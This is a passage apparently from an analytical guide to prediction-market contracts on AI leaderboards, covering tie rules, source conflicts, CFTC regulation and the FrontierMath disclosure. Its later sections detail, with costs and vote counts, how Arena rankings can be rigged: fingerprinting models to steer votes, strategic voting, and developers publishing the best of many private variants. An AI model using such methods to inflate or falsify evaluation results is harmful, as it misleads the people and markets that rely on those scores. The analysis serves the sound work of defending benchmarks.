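Suppose Pike 3 catches up with Marlin 2. Arena's page shows 1,500 for both, with overlapping intervals, and they share rank 1. The unrounded scores are 1,500.4 for Pike 3 and 1,499.7 for Marlin 2. Pike 3 has 9,000 votes and Marlin 2 has 21,000. Assume that the exchanges check the same table at the same moment, and that no other model is close.

| Terms | What decides | Who gets paid |
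|---|---|---|
| TOPMODEL | The displayed scores tie, so the model with more votes wins | Holders of Yes on Marlin 2 |
| Polymarket's June rule | Pike 3's unrounded score is higher | Holders of Yes on Pike 3 |
| TOPAI | A tie for first doesn't count | Nobody holding Yes, on that day's figures |
| Polymarket's Mistral rule, for both makers | A tie for first is enough | Holders of Yes on either company |

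The first row assumes that Kalshi would use the displayed scores, but Kalshi doesn't say whether it would use those or the unrounded ones. With the unrounded scores, Pike 3 would win in that row too, and a gap of 0.7 points would decide the contract. A gap that small implies no real difference between the models, but settling the contract on it is acceptable as long as both sides knew the rule when they traded.

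TOPMODEL's final tiebreak, after votes, is the earlier release. This can fail to settle a tie, since a company can release a model and its "thinking" version on the same day, and the parties may disagree about what counts as a release. Polymarket's final tiebreak is alphabetical order, which is unrelated to quality but always produces a winner because no two entries have the same name. Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* says that Polymarket's year-end company market first sorts by rank and then by unrounded score. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* explains that "Google" comes ahead of "xAI" if the two are still tied. Polymarket uses the names as it listed them, so a company can't win a tie by renaming itself.

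Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL*, the contract on LiveBench's coding average, splits the payout instead. If models from several companies tie for first, Yes on each company pays a dollar divided by the number of tied companies, rounded down to a whole cent, and No pays the rest. In a three-way tie, Yes pays 33 cents and No pays 67, so someone holding one Yes contract on each of the three companies would collect 99 cents.

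Splitting the dollar prevents anyone from losing everything over a tie, but it makes the price harder to interpret. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of leading alone and a 12% chance of being in a three-way tie. Yes is then worth 0.30 + 0.12 × 0.33, or about 34 cents, which matches neither the 30% chance of leading alone nor the 42% chance of at least sharing the lead.

Kalshi divides the payout by the number of tied companies, so two tied models from one company count once. The rule is less clear if one of three tied companies has no contract. CODINGMODEL defines a company as "a specified AI research organization", so Yes on each of the other two could pay 33 cents or 50 cents, depending on whether the third counts as specified.

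### Renamed models and late arrivals

Under TOPMODEL, if a model's name changes, the contract still applies to it under the new name. Kalshi doesn't address the harder case, where a new model is given the old name. A drafter could add that the contract covers only the version Arena was testing under that name when trading opened, although an unannounced update would be hard to spot.

New models are a more frequent problem. According to DeFi Rate's list of monthly results from August 2025 to October 2026, every model Kalshi had listed settled as No in three of the 15 months: July, September and October 2026. About $2 million went through those three markets. In each of those months a company won on Polymarket, where traders didn't have to guess the winning model.

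When an unlisted model can win, the prices of the listed Yes contracts should add up to less than a dollar. If there is a 20% chance that an unlisted model will finish first, the prices should total about 80 cents. A trader who buys all the contracts for 85 cents, thinking the set must pay a dollar, has overpaid.

Polymarket's June market has an option called "Other", which covers every model not on the list, and Polymarket adds no new models after creating the market. One option therefore always wins. For Polymarket's January company market, Accrue shows ten named companies, "Other", and 12 placeholders called Company A to Company L. Presumably the placeholders let Polymarket give a newcomer its own contract, and they had no trading. An exchange that uses placeholders should state in advance who can fill them and until when, since each newcomer that gets its own contract makes "Other" worth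 less.

### At one moment, or at any time before

A contract can depend on the figure at a single check or on whether the figure reaches a level at any time before a deadline. The second kind is more likely to pay out, and by more than people may expect. Suppose a model is just below a threshold, and random variation gives it a 2% chance of showing a qualifying score on any one day. At a single check, Yes wins 2% of the time. Over 90 daily checks, Yes would win 84% of the time (1 − 0.98^90) if the days were independent. Consecutive scores share most of their votes, so the real figure would be lower, though still well above 2%.

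"Any time" also needs a definition. Under AISPIKE, Kalshi pays if the score reaches the threshold after the contract is issued and before the date, but it checks the page only once a day, at 10 a.m. Eastern. A score that reaches the threshold at noon and falls below it by the next morning meets the condition as written, but the daily checks would miss it. The drafter could fix this by making the contract depend only on the daily readings.

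The deadline can also differ by most of a day. If a Kalshi contract of this type covers the period before 1 January, the last check is at 10 a.m. on 31 December. Polymarket's version runs until 11:59 p.m. that day, according to Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*. A model that reaches the threshold that afternoon therefore counts only on Polymarket.

A typing error is also more dangerous in these contracts. If the source shows a wrong score for one day, a single-check contract is affected only if the check falls on that day. An any-time contract might pay on the wrong score and close before anyone corrects it, and Kalshi would then ignore the correction. Requiring the score to hold at two daily checks in a row would prevent most such mistakes, but would delay settlement by a day.

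### A rule for the April market

With these choices made, Kalshi's one-sentence rule could have read:

> Yes pays $1 if the entry claude-opus-4-6-thinking has the highest score on LMArena's text leaderboard, "Overall" category, with style control off, at 10:00 a.m. New York time on 30 April 2026. The exchange compares the unrounded scores that LMArena publishes and disregards revisions made after that time. If entries tie for the highest score, the one whose name comes first alphabetically on the leaderboard at that time wins. If LMArena renames the entry, the contract applies to it under its new name. If the winning entry has no contract, all listed contracts settle as No.

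This wording leaves out rank because rank can't change the result. It still needs a rule for a missing page and someone with authority to apply it. Adding only the words "on LMArena's text leaderboard" to the original would have answered Gu and colleagues' main objection, but two careful readers could still have used different style settings.

### What exact wording costs

The rewritten contract is easier to settle, but its outcome is further from the question in its title. A model can have the highest style-off score in Arena's text table and be a poor choice for writing software. The winner may be barely ahead even on the text that Arena's visitors submit. On 24 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 1,539 to 1,528, according to DeFi Rate. By the formula above, Carbon should win about 51.6% of the votes between the two, but on that day's figures a contract on Carbon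 would have paid a dollar and a contract on Argon would have paid nothing.

This is basis risk. Writing "the best model" and trusting the exchange's judgment is a poor way to reduce it, because the exchange still has to choose a ranking and the traders have to guess which one. Suppose there are four respectable rankings, Claude leads three of them, and a trader thinks the exchange is equally likely to use any of the four. Yes is worth 75 cents to that trader even at the check time, when everyone can see all four rankings. No further fact about the models would move the price, because the remaining uncertainty is about what the exchange will do.

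Basis risk is easier to accept than the risk from a choice the exchange hasn't made yet, because a buyer can check for basis risk before trading. A software company that wants protection against a rival's better coding model can compare LiveBench's coding average with its own experience, and decide not to trade if the two are only weakly related.

Where the gap is too wide, it is better to use a different figure, defined just as exactly. The parties could use the average of several named columns, which would follow general ability more closely than any one of them. Each extra column has its own settings and could go missing, so two or three may be the practical limit. The exchange can also easily correct the title. "Which model will have the highest score on Arena's text leaderboard?" is less interesting than "What will be the top AI model this month?", but it is the question that the contract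 settles.

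## Choose a source that has no stake in the result

Exact wording settles which published figure counts, but the outcome still depends on whoever publishes it. Suppose Marlin Labs provided $900,000 of the Quarry Institute's $2 million budget last year. However precise the Marlin contract's wording, anyone holding No would have reason to worry that the institute might favor Marlin.

### What to ask about a source

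| Test | What a party to the Marlin contract should ask |
|---|---|
| Independence | Does the Institute, its staff or anyone who funds it gain if Marlin 2 passes or fails? |
| Published method | Could an outsider work out from the Institute's documents how it turns answers into a score? |
| Regular, timestamped publication | Does it post results on a schedule, with the date and hour? |
| Archive | Can anyone look up what the page showed on an earlier day? |
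| Policy on revisions | When does it correct a score, and does it mark the correction? |
| Money | Can it pay for staff and test runs until the contract expires, with some time over for disputes? |

Some failures are easy to work around. If the Institute keeps no archive, the exchange can save its own copy of the page at the check time. If the Institute has no policy on revisions, the contract can count the first figure and ignore later ones. If the Institute runs out of money in June 2027, a fallback rule can divide the stakes, but it can't supply the missing score. Contract wording also does little to protect against a director who secretly owns 10,000 Yes contracts.

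The Institute has to be independent of the traders and of the companies it tests, which want high scores for commercial reasons. The terms of a gift can matter more than its size. Marlin Labs has little influence over the Institute if it paid the $900,000 once and can't take it back. But if it decides every January whether to pay again, the Institute could lose 45% of its income over a disappointing score in December.

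The Institute should also know that money depends on its figure, and agree to that use. Keeping the contract secret from staff wouldn't reliably prevent cheating. Employees who have never heard of a contract have no reason to cheat on it, but exchanges publish their terms, so a dishonest employee can find it as easily as any trader. Secrecy would also leave honest employees unprepared. They may redesign the results page on the morning of the check, or mention an unpublished score to a friend. An Institute that has agreed to its role can forbid staff to trade, warn the exchange before it changes the test, and keep its records until the contract settles.

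The Institute can also refuse, since a small nonprofit may not want angry messages from people who lost money over a small difference in a score. If the exchange offers it a fee to agree, the Institute gains a stake in the exchange's business, which is a milder problem than a stake in whether the contract settles Yes or No.

### LIBOR

For decades, the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR), which regulators have since retired, set the interest on loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each working day, a panel of large banks estimated what they would have to pay to borrow from other banks. The publisher dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest.

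The banks held large positions in contracts that settled on LIBOR. Traders at several banks asked the colleagues who submitted the estimates to raise or lower them slightly. During the financial crisis, some banks also submitted low estimates to look healthier than they were. In June 2012, Barclays agreed to pay about $450 million to US and British authorities, and other banks later paid penalties too.

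Dropping the highest and lowest estimates limited how far one bank could move LIBOR, but a bank could still profit by lying. Suppose a panel has 16 banks and LIBOR is the average of the middle eight estimates. One of those eight banks expects to pay 2.50% but reports 2.60%. Its estimate moves into the top four, which the publisher drops, and the lowest of the old top four, say 2.54%, replaces it in the average. LIBOR rises by 0.04/8, or 0.005 of a percentage point, which is worth $125,000 over three months on a $10 billion position. The false estimate costs the bank nothing, because it doesn't have to borrow at the rate it reports.

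A table that copies scores from AI companies' announcements has the same weakness, and averaging can't reduce it because each company supplies the only score for its own model.

### Professional standards and US rules

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a body of national market regulators, responded to the scandal in 2013 by publishing 19 principles for financial benchmarks. They make one administrator responsible for the whole benchmark, including any work it outsources. The administrator should disclose and manage its conflicts of interest, publish its method, give reasons for changing it, hear complaints, submit to audits and keep records for five years. Outsiders who submit figures that a benchmark depends on should follow a code of conduct.

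The principles have no legal force of their own, and IOSCO wrote them with interest rates and price indices in mind. Under one of them, the administrator should base the benchmark on prices set by supply and demand, which don't exist for a test score. Most of the others apply well to AI evaluations. For instance, a leaderboard's operator who planned to turn style control on by default would tell users in advance and explain why.

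US exchanges also have a legal duty not to list contracts that are "readily susceptible to manipulation", and the CFTC gives detailed guidance on this rule in Appendix C to Part 38 of its regulations. For a cash-settled contract, which pays money according to a published figure instead of delivering goods, the exchange should consider whether the figure is reliable, timely, publicly available and accepted in the trade. If a private third party calculates the figure, the exchange should verify that its practices leave little opportunity or motive to distort the figure. One example in the guidance is a ban on derivatives trading by employees. The exchange should also consider whether it needs a licence to use the figure and, where practicable, sign an information-sharing agreement with the third party, who would then almost certainly know that contracts settle on its figure.

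The guidance is written for figures based on market prices. It includes a warning about prices that come from few transactions, and the nearest equivalent on a leaderboard is probably a model with few votes.

No official has to approve the source before trading starts. According to the CFTC's March 2026 notice in the Federal Register, an exchange can itself certify that a contract complies with the law, as long as the CFTC receives the certification at least one business day before listing. Exchanges certified about 1,600 event contracts in 2025, up from an average of about five a year from 2006 to 2020. The exchange, which earns fees when people trade, is therefore the first to judge the source.

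CFTC staff asked for more evidence of that judgment in an advisory the same month. In the passage InGame quotes, they expect an exchange to identify its specific data sources and assess their "reliability, objectivity, and manipulation resistance". This mostly spells out an existing duty, which Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* describes as a "continued obligation".

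The March notice consists mostly of questions. The CFTC asks how to tell whether an event contract is readily susceptible to manipulation, and what rules exchanges should have for deciding outcomes. It also asks what to do about events that a single person or a small group controls. The release date of an AI model is one such event. The CFTC points out that exchanges must already prevent disruptions of the cash-settlement process.

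In June the CFTC proposed a rule that uses the phrase "settlement integrity deficits". The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 12 June, concerns the CFTC's power to ban event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity. To decide whether such a contract is against the public interest, the CFTC would ask whether the contract's particular features make settlement unreliable, invite manipulation or let insiders exploit private information. It would weigh the answers along with other factors, and no single factor would be decisive. PTG (2026), a group of trading firms, urged in its comments that settlement rest on "objective, verifiable data".

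Most contracts on AI tests fall outside that power, because the CFTC looks at the event that settles the contract. In one of its examples, a contract on whether oil closes above $120 doesn't involve war, even though wars move the price, because a published price settles the contract. By the same reasoning, a contract on a model's published score in a hacking test wouldn't involve crime, but a contract on whether a model breaks into a real bank probably would.

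The CFTC has since approved a final rule, "Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations", on 4 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect in 60 days and that "gaming" now means the "game itself", as opposed to the bet. Since chess is a game, Kalshi's contract on whether a language model has beaten a chess grandmaster may come within the rule. The CFTC would still have to find the contract contrary to the public interest before banning it. An exchange with such a contract should check the factors in the final text, which may differ from those of June.

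For an ordinary contract on a test score, the general duty and Appendix C still matter most. KPMG (2026) notes that later rulemakings may address the core principles for exchanges, which include that duty.

### Who publishes AI scores, and who pays them

Exchanges mostly use Arena, and sometimes LiveBench, but other bodies publish scores. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, maintains FrontierMath. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some models before their release. ARC Prize, Epoch AI and the Institute all use held-out tests, whose questions they try to keep from developers until the test is run, or even afterward.

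| Source | Who pays | Who can see the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Investors, and AI developers who buy evaluations | Visitors write them, and the developers' models receive them |
| LiveBench | Abacus.AI, an AI company, sponsors it | Everyone sees older questions; the operators hold back the newest for a time |
| ARC Prize | Donors | The foundation, and any developer whose computers run the model during the test |
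| Epoch AI | Mainly charitable grants, plus commissions, including one from OpenAI | For FrontierMath, Epoch and, for most problems, OpenAI |
| AI Security Institute | UK taxpayers | Its staff, and a developer whose computers run the model |
| Developers' own reports | The developer | The developer, whenever it runs the test itself |

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company that raised $100 million in 2025. It sells evaluations to some of the developers it ranks, much as credit-rating agencies take fees from the companies whose debt they rate. Arena's visitors decide each comparison, which limits the company's power to favour a customer, but its staff choose which votes to discard and which settings to display. Another risk is that anyone with money on the result can vote.

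LiveBench marks answers against fixed solutions instead of relying on voters. Its sponsor, Abacus.AI, sells access to other companies' models and has released its own, so it has a business interest in the rankings. A model's score can also change when the operators replace questions, even if the model stays the same, so a contract on a LiveBench score has to specify which release of the test it uses.

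ARC Prize's co-founders, François Chollet and Mike Knoop, also started an AI research company called Ndea. This is a serious conflict of interest in any contract on Ndea's results, though it is harmless in a contract comparing OpenAI's and Google's models. Also, once ARC Prize has tested a model that only its developer can run, the secrecy of the held-out questions depends on the developer's promises about what it stores.

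A government institute has no customers to please. It may share its government's interest in how domestic companies compare with foreign ones, but a trader can usually judge how much that matters to a particular score. Timing is a bigger obstacle, because the AI Security Institute gets early access to models through voluntary agreements with developers and decides which results to publish and when. An exchange therefore can't rely on it to settle a monthly contract. The Institute could work quite well for two parties who can wait a year for one report and agree to a refund if it never comes.

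Developers publish the quickest and most detailed results, often on launch day. Their reports are useful evidence in a dispute over how someone ran a test. But if a contract on a developer's score uses that developer's report as its source, the party that most wants a high score controls the figure.

For a contract that settles every month, Arena is hard to replace because it updates often and covers most well-known models. For a large contract on a single result, Epoch AI or ARC Prize is usually better, provided that it runs the test itself and the parties have read its disclosures.

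### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Those disclosures can arrive late. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of hard, unpublished problems written by mathematicians. On 20 December OpenAI claimed that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, up from about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch updated its paper to disclose that OpenAI had supported the work, which many of the mathematicians hadn't known. In January 2025 Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set that Epoch was preparing to hold back.

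Critics objected that OpenAI could have trained o3 on the problems. It could also have used them less visibly, to choose which version of a model to release. Others thought some mathematicians would have declined to help if they had known who was paying.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He called the lack of openness a mistake and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that the held-back set would let Epoch check scores for itself.

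The reply deals squarely with the secrecy, less so with the access. An outsider can't verify a verbal agreement. The held-back set is better protection, but Epoch planned it at 50 problems, which is small. Suppose a model's true score is 25% and Epoch compares its result on those 50 with its result on 250 that OpenAI has seen. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.25 × 0.75/50 + 0.25 × 0.75/250) = 0.067

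or nearly 7 percentage points. Epoch would need a gap of about 13 points before it could rule out chance at the usual 95% level. It would catch a model that had memorised the shared problems, and could easily miss one that had gained 5 points from them.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%. The drop from 25% is weak evidence of cheating, because OpenAI had changed the model since December and may have given it more computing time in its own test, and the set of problems had also changed. But a contract on whether o3 would score at least 20% on FrontierMath would have settled as Yes on OpenAI's figure and No on Epoch's. A new contract on FrontierMath should specify Epoch's own run. The parties could go further and use only the held-back problems, if they can accept a standard error of about 6 points in the score.

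### When the company announces its own result

Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE*, the terms for contracts on whether an AI company releases a certain model before a certain date, makes that company the source. The company therefore both controls the event and documents it. Fraud is probably not the main worry, because a company can't easily fake the release of a product that the public can try to use.

Releases that are only partly public cause the trouble. Under Kalshi's terms, a release to some paying members counts but a closed beta doesn't. If a developer gives 500 paying customers early access, whether it calls this a "beta" or a "release" could decide the contract. Its staff may also know weeks ahead that the launch has been delayed. Kalshi sets a position accountability level of $25,000 per member. At that level, an exchange can typically question a trader and order them to stop buying. Someone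 who bought $25,000 of No contracts at 40 cents each would make a $37,500 profit if the launch missed the date.

The developer will always be involved in the event, but Kalshi could avoid relying on it to report the outcome. The rule could require that an ordinary paid account, opened by Kalshi, can use the model at the check time. Kalshi's staff would then need to record the attempt, and the developer's choice of label would no longer affect the result.

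Test scores are harder to check by trying the product. AI companies claimed perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each, but the organisers do not appear to have confirmed them. The claims may well be true, and any good mathematician can mark the proofs a company publishes. Still, a contract on "a perfect score at the Olympiad" would leave its holders arguing over whether the company's own marking is enough.

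The choice of marker was already an issue a year earlier, in 2025, when Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced scores of 35 out of 42. The Olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI relied on three former medallists. Even the official marking covered only the written proofs. The Olympiad's president said that the organisers couldn't check how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped. A contract that requires the model to work unaided needs a source that monitors the model while it runs, which the Olympiad doesn't do.

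If a contract requires the organisers' confirmation, it should also specify what happens if they don't reply. A contract worded "Yes only if the organisers confirm the score by 31 December" resolves to No if they stay silent. That rule is clear, and traders will price in the chance that a busy committee of mathematicians never replies.

### A neutral source that publishes late

A source with no stake in a contract can still decide its outcome by accident. One contract on a US government shutdown depended on a government web page, and a late update to that page determined who got paid. Officials update such pages for federal workers and the public, who may not care whether a notice goes up at 11 p.m. or 9 a.m. the next day.

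Suppose the president signs a law at 10 p.m. on Wednesday that ends a shutdown, and the page changes at 9 a.m. on Thursday. A contract on the shutdown's last day could settle as Wednesday if its rule uses the date in the notice, or as Thursday if it uses the time when the notice appears. Either rule is workable, but traders have to know which one their contract uses.

The Marlin contract has the same weakness, since a score that the Institute posts in January comes too late to settle it as Yes. The parties could instead accept any test run by 31 December, as long as the Institute posts the result by the end of January. The contract would then better reflect how good Marlin 2 was in 2027. But the parties would have to trust the Institute about the date as well as the score, because anyone can see when a score is posted, while often only the Institute knows when it ran the test.

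## Make manipulation cost more than it pays

Even a neutral source has employees, and a leaderboard also has voters and developers who send it models. Someone in any of these groups could change the published figure. A contract can't make them honest, but it can make cheating a bad investment. Manipulation pays if

N × P × Δp > C + F

N is the number of contracts the manipulator holds, P is the payout on each, and Δp is how much the interference raises the chance of that payout. C is the cost of the interference, including trading costs, and F is the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught times the resulting loss. This is Nechepurenko's subtraction from the first section, with the gain split into N, P and Δp.

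Suppose a Yes contract on Marlin 2 costs 20 cents and pays $1 if the model passes, a fair price given its 20% chance of passing. A trader can raise that chance to 90% by paying someone at the Quarry Institute $30,000. The trader also faces a 5% chance of losing $200,000 in fines and legal costs, which adds $10,000 to the expected cost.

| | No cap | Cap of 25,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts held | 125,000 | 25,000 |
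| Price paid for them | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected gain, at 70 cents each | $87,500 | $17,500 |
| Bribe plus expected penalty | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected profit | $47,500 | −$22,500 |

The scheme breaks even at about 57,000 contracts. Even if the bribe guaranteed a pass, the capped trader would gain only 80 cents a contract, or $20,000 in total. At that contract price, no scheme that costs more than $20,000 is worth trying from one account, so an exchange that enforces the cap doesn't have to guess how a trader would manipulate the result.

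The starting price matters too. A contract that costs 90 cents can gain at most 10 cents, so manipulators should prefer long shots.

### Developers: test many versions, publish the best

A developer can raise its score without bribing anyone, because Arena lets companies test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels and release the one that scores best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using about 2 million comparisons and 243 models from 42 developers. They counted 27 models that Meta tested privately in the run-up to the Llama 4 release.

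If all 27 were equally good, their scores would still differ by luck, and Meta would see the luckiest one at the top. On average, that score would be 2.0 standard errors above the true value. As a rough check, about one score in 27 (3.7%) should be at least 1.8 standard errors above the average.

For an Arena score, the standard error is roughly 347/√n points after n votes, if the model's opponents are about as strong as it is and have well-established scores of their own. Choosing the best of several equal versions then adds this many points:

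| Versions tested | Standard errors gained | Points, with 1,000 votes each | Points, with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 13 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 25 | 14 |

These gains are small, since a 13-point lead corresponds to winning about 52% of votes. But a 13-point gain would have been enough to overturn Gemini 4 Carbon's 11-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon in November.

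The method also works on a fixed test. A version of Marlin 2 with a true score of 57% reaches 60% on Quarry about one time in ten. If Marlin Labs tried 27 equally good versions and their results were independent, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would pass. The real chance would be lower, because all the versions face the same 500 questions and tend to get the same ones right.

Arena disputed much of *The Leaderboard Illusion* in a published reply. It estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. It also objected to a plot showing gains of more than 100 points, because the plot came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena is probably right that the effect of luck alone is modest.

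They also disagreed about an experiment in which Singh and her co-authors submitted the same model twice. Arena gives the two scores as 1,069 and 1,054, with margins of error of roughly 20 to 27 points, and concludes that the difference was noise. It probably was, but a developer who could publish the first score and withdraw the second would have gained from that noise. (Several of the authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as they disclose.)

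In practice, the versions a company tests differ in how well they please voters, so the highest score reflects real differences as well as luck. Arena considers picking the best version a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. That is reasonable if the company then releases the model that earned the score to the public.

The Llama 4 model that Meta released to the public differed from the one it entered on the leaderboard, which was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Willison (2025) reproduces a statement in which the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. The operators then added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

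### What Arena has changed

Singh and her co-authors wanted Arena to publish every private result permanently and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) adopts neither proposal. Developers may still test as many versions as Arena has capacity for and receive the results privately. But if Arena collected votes for a model before the model's release, Arena now marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

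The version of the rules that Arena (2026) published on 30 April goes further. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ, or if the model isn't public within two weeks of the score. The developer must also commit publicly to that deadline, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

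These rules would probably have caught the Llama 4 substitution, but perhaps too late to help a trader. If Arena posts a preliminary score on 28 April and removes the model on 12 May, a contract that settles on 30 April will already have paid out.

New votes reduce the boost gradually. Suppose the best of 27 versions starts with 3,000 votes and a lucky boost of 13 points. After another 2,000 votes, the boost is still about 8 points if Arena counts all 5,000 together, but it would be zero if Arena counted only the new ones. A contract can't change how Arena calculates its scores, but it should normally exclude preliminary scores.

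### Voters: how many votes does it take?

Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so a voter who has bet on the result must first work out which model wrote which answer.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) shows that it is fairly easy to recognise a model by its answers. The researchers collected answers from 22 models to the same prompts and trained a simple program to recognise each model by its choice of words. With well-chosen prompts, the program identified most models more than 95% of the time. They then simulated a cheat on a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real votes. The cheat sends prompts, votes for the target model whenever the program recognises it, and otherwise abstains.

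| Move in the simulation | Rigged votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd place to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th place to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th place to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

A small number of rigged votes is enough to change the ranking because the leading scores are close together. If a model has won half of its n votes against similar opponents, k extra wins raise its score by about 347k/n points. Suppose Pike 3 has 9,000 votes and trails Marlin 2 by 8 points. About 210 rigged votes would close the gap. Most of the attacker's work is sending prompts until Pike 3 happens to appear.

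Huang and colleagues divide the cost of manipulation into three parts: training the program, obtaining accounts, and paying for each prompt or vote. Without defences, a single account is enough and the total is about $440. When they wrote, Arena already had defences such as bot detection and limits on how fast a person could vote, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs.

They also propose ignoring votes on prompts that someone has used before. The cheat would then have to train a new program for every prompt, at about $2.20 each. Moving from second place to first would take 45,000 prompts and cost about $99,000. That is about five times the maximum profit on 25,000 contracts bought at 20 cents each, but almost equal to the maximum profit on 125,000.

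*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to think that $99,000 is too high. The paper's program could tell 25 models apart with nearly 80% accuracy on prompts it wasn't trained on, so a cheat might not need to retrain it each time.

They also found a way for a cheat to make nearly every vote help the target model. Arena calculates all its scores together, so a vote between two models also affects the others' scores. If Pike 3 is just behind Marlin 2, a cheat can help Pike 3 by voting for Tern 1 whenever it is matched against Marlin 2. In a simulation where the cheat always knew the models' names, 20,000 votes cast this way moved a model up by about ten places, compared with four when the cheat voted only in the target's own matches. But the targets ranked about 92nd out of 129 on average, and first place may be harder to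 reach.

The defences that Min and colleagues tested were only partly effective. Suspending people who cast the same vote 100 times in a row removed about 80% of the gain from the crudest strategy. Discarding votes whose winner had less than a 30% chance, based on past scores, still left a gain of six or seven places. Cheats could also evade a test for unusual voting patterns by voting honestly about a fifth of the time.

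One method of manipulation is hard to detect because every vote can be honest. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, point out that a voter who wants Pike 3 to win can write every prompt in a language that Pike 3 handles unusually well and vote for the better answer, without having to identify any model. A filter for surprising votes wouldn't catch this, but Arena could limit how much any one language counts towards the overall score.

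Fleisig and colleagues also tested strategic voting on public data with about 100,000 votes and 55 models. Moving a model up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 rigged votes, but models in second to fourth place were harder to move than lower-ranked ones.

Arena had collected more than 5 million votes by February 2026, which makes the scores of established models harder to rig. New models, which often decide monthly contracts, are less protected because they start with few votes. Arena also shows new models to visitors more often so that their scores settle quickly, which reduces the number of prompts a cheat has to send.

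No one has shown that any of this has happened. In early 2025, Huang and colleagues reported that Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard, though this covers only attempts that Arena could detect.

A change to Arena's ranking may have made it easier to manipulate contracts that don't pay for a tie, such as Kalshi's TOPAI. Under the old Rank (UB), a cheat had to create a lead wide enough to separate the models' confidence intervals. Arena now gives every model a unique rank by score and shows possible ties separately, as a range of ranks. If Kalshi uses the new rank column, a lead of any size would be enough.

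### Editors: one change to a page

Someone who can edit the source used to settle a contract can manipulate the outcome without sending thousands of prompts. In November 2025 Polymarket had a contract on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by the middle of the month. The contract used an online map by the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group. 404 Media reported that the map showed a Russian advance at a key road junction shortly before the contract settled as Yes, and that the advance then disappeared. The Institute said someone had made the change without approval. Claims that the editor did it for money, or for somebody who had bet on Yes, remain allegations.

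For such an editor, C is close to zero, so only the expected penalty can deter them. If they buy 25,000 contracts at 20 cents each and the edit is certain to work, they gain $20,000. If the penalty is a $40,000 fine, the edit is profitable on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 50%. Losing a job might be a much larger penalty, but mainly for someone who expects to keep it.

The source can make manipulation harder by keeping a public log of edits and requiring a second person to approve each change, so that a dishonest editor needs an accomplice. The parties to the contract can also require the figure that settles it to stay on the page for at least two days, which gives the editor's colleagues time to notice and reverse a false figure.

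### Does Kalshi's limit bind?

Kalshi's contracts on Arena scores include a number that looks like the cap in the first example. It takes three forms:

| Contract | Position accountability level |
|---|---|
| Kalshi's TOPMODEL, on the top model at one moment | $25,000 per strike, per member |
| Kalshi's TOPAI, on reaching first place by a date | 25,000 contracts per member |
| Kalshi's AISPIKE, on reaching a score by a date | 25,000 contracts per strike, per member |

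A strike is one version of the contract, such as the one on Marlin 2. At 20 cents per contract, a trader can buy 125,000 contracts if $25,000 means money spent, but only 25,000 if it means the maximum payout.

None of these numbers is a hard cap. In a notice to the CFTC about many of its contracts, Kalshi replaced "Position Limit" with "Position Accountability Level". A trader may not exceed a position limit, but exceeding an accountability level only gives the exchange grounds to step in. The cap in the first example therefore constrains a trader only if Kalshi notices the position and acts before the contract settles.

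Setting a level per strike also lets a trader bet on the same event in several ways. Suppose Marlin 2 has a 20% chance of finishing first and Pike 3 has a 70% chance. A cheat who can raise Marlin 2's chance to 90% and cut Pike 3's to 5% can buy 25,000 Yes contracts on Marlin 2 and 25,000 No contracts on Pike 3. The expected gain is $17,500 on the first and $16,250 on the second, so the second strike nearly doubles the reward. An exchange can prevent this by applying one limit to all contracts that settle on the same leaderboard reading.

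Positions held in friends' accounts or on other exchanges are harder to control. Kalshi and Polymarket both have contracts on Arena's text table, so one successful manipulation could pay out on both.

### Who may trade

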